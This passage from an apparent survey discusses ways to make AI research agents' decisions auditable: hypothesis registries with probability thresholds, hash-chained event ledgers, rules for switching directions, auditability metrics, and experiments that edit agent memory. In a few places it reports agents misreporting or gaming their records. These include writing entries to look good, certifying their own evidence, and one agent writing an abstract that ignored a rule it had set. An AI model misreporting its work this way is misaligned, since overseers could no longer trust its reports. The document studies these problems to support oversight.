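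*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes an architecture that further separates the writer from the agent under audit by letting only a supervising agent write to the log. Each time the supervisor rejects a sub-agent's proposal, it records the rejection and the rule the proposal would have broken. This suits decisions that follow rules, but a supervisor explaining why a research agent preferred one direction to another would have to guess from the same text as any other reader.

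*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A harness can log the plans and the information directly, but it can log only the agent's statement about the influence, so the record should label that statement as the agent's own.

Records also go out of date. *Lore* (2026) points out that separate decision files often fall behind the code, and proposes putting the decision in the commit message, which stays attached to the change it explains. A research agent can do this when it changes code, but B's crash might produce no commit, so the harness would need to store that entry elsewhere.

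### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

A stricter design makes the record part of doing the research. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe a harness from July 2026 called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent manages its hypotheses through a registry, as follows:

1. The agent proposes a hypothesis with a testable prediction, a prior probability and a reason for that probability.
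2. It tests the hypothesis with its usual tools.
3. It attaches the result as evidence, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability.
4. For computations and analyses, it must also certify that the setup was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the registry keeps the evidence but leaves the probability unchanged.
5. It requests a verdict. The registry allows "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it can shelve it as "dormant" with an explicit reason.

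The registry keeps a separate log for each hypothesis and only adds to it. Each entry includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so an auditor should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

Under these rules, if the agent had proposed B with a probability of 0.35 and declined to certify the crashed run, the probability would have stayed at 0.35 and the registry would have rejected the verdict "refuted". The agent could have marked B dormant and given the lack of memory as the reason. But the protocol treats dormant as a final state and doesn't require a condition for reopening, so the decision record above needs an extra field for one.

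The registry can also show a change of direction as it happens. In one run, the agent was asked to explain how certain crystals arrange their atoms. It proposed an electronic mechanism with a confidence of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after the evidence came in. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. These two refutations led the agent to an exception that became part of its final rule.

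Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with a planning agent on one research question, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on belief updates. With the protocol, a belief update followed a piece of evidence 78% of the time.

The difference is partly due to how belief updates were measured. The study automatically counted an update whenever the agent using the protocol attached evidence that changed a probability. The planning agent had no such tool, so a model had to look for updates in that agent's free text. The planning agent may have changed its mind without stating a belief. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the protocol produces a record that planning alone does not. The study did not compare the quality of the agents' conclusions, so it doesn't show that the protocol led to better ones.

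Across three research questions, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

The thresholds make the second reading harder to dismiss. A hypothesis with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies these odds by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. "Supported" requires odds of at least 4, and "refuted" requires odds of at most 0.25. The next table applies this to the average prior for each way of creating a hypothesis.

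| Origin of the hypothesis | Average prior | Evidence needed for "supported" | Evidence needed for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.35 | 7.4 to 1 in favor | 2.2 to 1 against |
| Inspired by another | 0.56 | 3.1 to 1 in favor | 5.1 to 1 against |
| Refined from another | 0.70 | 1.7 to 1 in favor | 9.3 to 1 against |
| Merged from several | 0.81 | None | 17 to 1 against |

The average merged hypothesis starts above the threshold for support. This may be reasonable, because the agent can merge or refine only hypotheses that already have evidence or a verdict. But the agent could count the same evidence twice, once for the parents and again in the child's prior.

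The lack of reversals is also weak evidence about the quality of the priors. If an agent assigns accurate priors of 0.8 to ten independent hypotheses, two should turn out false on average, but there is an 11% chance that none does. Merged hypotheses share evidence, so they are not independent, which makes a run without reversals even more likely. A better test would be to reverse the data behind a high-prior hypothesis, as Zhang and Li did with gene activity, and see whether the agent abandons it.

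The word "validated" also needs care, because the agent certifies its own evidence. If the agent certified B's crash as a proper negative result, the registry would accept that certification. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-assessment with programmed checks where possible, or with an independent auditor. The record will also be incomplete if the agent doesn't use the tools. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. The harness could have detected this by comparing completed jobs with the registry.

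### Event ledgers

*Research Ledger Lite*, which an AI agent wrote and Shiro Takagi edited, is a lighter design. It has seven types of event: claims, evidence, experiments, decisions, failures, belief updates and artifacts. It imposes no probabilities or thresholds. The schema rejects any event without an anchor that a reader could inspect, such as a commit, an output file or a command transcript. A hash chain links the entries.

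In a trial on one finished research run, 733 raw events became 38 ledger entries, including five decisions and three belief updates. The other 695 were retries, tool noise and messages between sub-agents. The trial shows that the format can shorten a log, but not that it keeps the right events. Retries can matter a great deal to a choice of direction, because an agent that abandons an option after one crash has treated it differently from one that tries five times. The published breakdown of the 38 entries mentions failed reproductions but has no separate count of failures, so a reader can't tell how many there were.

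The ledger's entries for that run were also made afterwards. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) want a record to distinguish entries made during the run from later reconstructions. Their proposal from Argonne National Laboratory is a common format for events that different research systems could exchange. The format treats each draft, plan, dataset or claim as an object with its own identifier, and records the event that produced it and the earlier objects it was derived from.

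Two of its rules apply directly to choices of direction. Adding or removing an option is recorded as an event with a time and a stated rule, so removed options stay in the history. An event can also list objects as context without implying that the agent derived anything from them. In the example, the plan for the report on A could list the first summary as context, which would show that the agent had the summary in view, but not that it caused the plan. Human instructions get their own events, which would have made the example directions in Safdar and Saadeldin's study easy to find. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers find errors faster with such records.

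### Evidence before a change of direction

Some harnesses require the agent to give a reason before it leaves a line of work. Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one, AutoMIP, for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and describe it in *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming*. It keeps a pool of five to ten research directions, each with a hypothesis, supporting evidence, starting requirements, risks and a status. A separate tree stores the experiments and their code.

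The agent can refine its current direction freely. Before switching to another, it must record evidence for at least one of four conditions: two related attempts failed in the same way, something refuted the core idea, no concrete refinement remains, or an unused direction addresses a failure the agent has observed. A single unexplained timeout or an attractive new idea is not enough. Before creating the new branch, the agent also records which earlier state it will build on and why.

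This would have made it harder, but not impossible, to drop B after a single crash. AutoMIP's instructions list a resource constraint among the things that can refute a core idea. That makes sense for an optimization method, which is useless if it doesn't fit in memory. It would be wrong for B, because running out of memory doesn't show whether short training texts caused the failure. A rule borrowed from optimization would need separate entries for "can't run here" and "false".

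Once the agent has justified leaving a direction, AutoMIP picks the next one at random from the unused part of the pool. An auditor can therefore find a written reason for leaving the old direction but none for choosing the new one, so a record should state that the choice was random.

Gu and colleagues tested the system on 20 problems, with and without some of its parts. The full version solved 15, the version without the pool 12, and the version without the tree 10. The gap of three problems could easily be due to chance, and removing the pool also removed the random selection. Neither comparison tests the rule about evidence by itself, since the version without the pool keeps the conditions for switching.

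### Measures of auditability

A team that keeps records will want to know whether they are good enough. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures for agents that write research reports:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
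- Contradiction transparency is the share of real conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The measures are a proposal, illustrated with an invented example rather than tested in an experiment. Contradiction transparency is the hardest to compute, because someone first has to find all the conflicts, including those the system missed.

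They would also give a perfect score to a misleading account of a choice. Suppose a report contains only the claim "A has the most evidence of the three options" and links it to the records of all three. Coverage and soundness are both 1, no sources conflict, and an expert can check the claim in a minute. A reader may still conclude that the agent tested all three.

An auditor could count branches as well as claims, by listing every option in the history and calculating the share whose recorded status matches the evidence. In the example, that share would be at most two in three after the first summary, because B's status is wrong, and three in three with the decision record.

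Rasheed and colleagues also require that a reviewer be able to verify claims without repeating experiments. This is a sensible standard for factual claims, but a causal claim about a choice, such as "the crash made the agent more likely to report on A", usually can't meet it because the evidence comes from replays. For such causal claims, the record can only make the replays easier to set up.

### Reasons written for the reader

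As with the decision blocks in Atlas, an agent can write a record to look good, even when it writes the entry before the result is known. The best defense is to rely on fields that someone can check. For example, an auditor can open a link to an error log and see whether it shows an out-of-memory error. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* has an example of a written commitment that an auditor could enforce. In one run, the agent set a rule for judging its main result before seeing any results, then wrote an abstract that ignored the rule. The reviewing agent caught this because the rule was in the run's records, and the agent corrected the paper. In another run, the selection record admitted that the mathematical question didn't depend on new technology, although the instructions asked for one that did. Agents can evidently write unflattering entries, though two cases don't show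 how often they do.

A record may also formalize a choice that the agent has already made. In each of those five runs, a second model raised 21 to 26 points of criticism about the top five candidates, and the agent kept its original choice. The agent may have settled on that choice before the critique. But the critique changed how the agent framed or tested its question in every run, and the instructions barred the agent from using the critic's rankings, so the result doesn't prove that the exercise served no purpose.

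If an investigator restarts copies of the agent from a checkpoint saved before it wrote the comparison, and they choose the same candidate nearly every time, the comparison probably didn't determine the choice. The format should also let the agent enter "no comparison made", as in the entry for B, because an agent that is required to give a reason for preferring the winner may invent one.

### Editing the record

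Another way to test a record is to change it and see whether the agent's behavior changes too. The nearest published experiment is in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which studied agents that were not doing research. They spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and rocks and wrote what they learned in memory files. One agent had learned to make new blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from its files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, which is as many as the starting supply of blocks allows. Its scores on three other goals did not change. This selective effect is good evidence that the agent used its notes on the technique.

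For the A/B/C example, an investigator could restore the state after the first compaction, with the decision record in the context, and give copies of the agent one of four versions:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The original entry | How often the agent returns to B |
| B's status changed to "negative result", with a matching log | Whether the agent uses the status |
| The reason for A changed to "stronger evidence" | Whether the agent uses the reason |
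| The same content in different words | Whether any edit changes behavior |

If the number of copies that return to B falls only when the investigator changes B's status, the agent relies on the status, and the written reason has little effect on what it does next. The error log on disk has to match the edited status, or the agent may notice the conflict. The investigator also has to edit a copy and recompute its hashes.

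The timing of an edit may matter too. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) varies the content of a memory and whether a web agent can see it only at the first step, at every step, or only at later steps. It then tests whether the memory changes an action, whether the change persists, and whether the agent recovers if the memory was wrong. An investigator could run the same three tests with a false status on B.

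Reading the transcript takes fewer resources but often leaves unclear whether a memory item influenced the work. In *MemoSync* (2026), a separate review of the transcript labels each memory item as violated, having shaped the work, not applicable, or having no visible effect. *MemoSync* keeps the review's findings separate from the agent's own citations. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) illustrates the limits of such labels with an agent that receives a note about adding a delay between retries and later adds one. If the agent had only printed the code before receiving the note, the judge credits the note. If it had already asked whether the retries needed a delay, the note's influence is undetermined, because the idea could have come from the note or from the agent's earlier question.

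Even a clear result from editing a record shows only that the record affects later steps. It doesn't show that the record was true when the agent wrote it, because an agent that follows its records will follow false ones too.

### What recording changes, and what it misses

A record that the agent reads also changes the research. The entry for B is meant to do this, but runs with a record may not be representative of runs without one. A poor format could also push the agent towards hypotheses that are easy to write down or settle. These effects matter less if a team always uses the same recorder, since the agent with the recorder is the one the team needs to understand. Otherwise, the team can compare runs in which the agent sees the record, runs in which the harness hides it, and runs with no record. A hidden record interferes least, but it can't remind the agent about B.

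Small choices, such as a sample limit, are harder to capture because people don't usually write decision records for them. *Lore* notes that architecture records miss most function-level choices. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) automatically records routine choices as a model writes code, since there are too many to document by hand. Yin and colleagues suggest recording identifiers and hashes for most objects and fuller entries for the important ones. They call how much detail to record the hardest open question.

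A project should therefore keep the raw log and use the decision records as an index to it. BRED's log of past rounds covers only the choices its designers placed between rounds, whereas the checkpoints that Queen and colleagues built cover every action. A project needs something like both, because nobody can tell in advance which small steps will matter.

In the example, triggers for first experiments, failed jobs, compactions and deferrals would produce entries at steps 1, 3, 4 and 6. They would miss step 5, where the chance of ending in A rises by 0.12, because the agent is building tools for A, which looks like ordinary work. The harness could also request an entry whenever one option has used more than half of the budget while another has no result. That might catch step 5, but it would also produce some unnecessary entries. If a direction forms through dozens of steps that each matter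 less than step 5, no practical set of triggers will catch them all, and an investigator will still need the full log and the replays.
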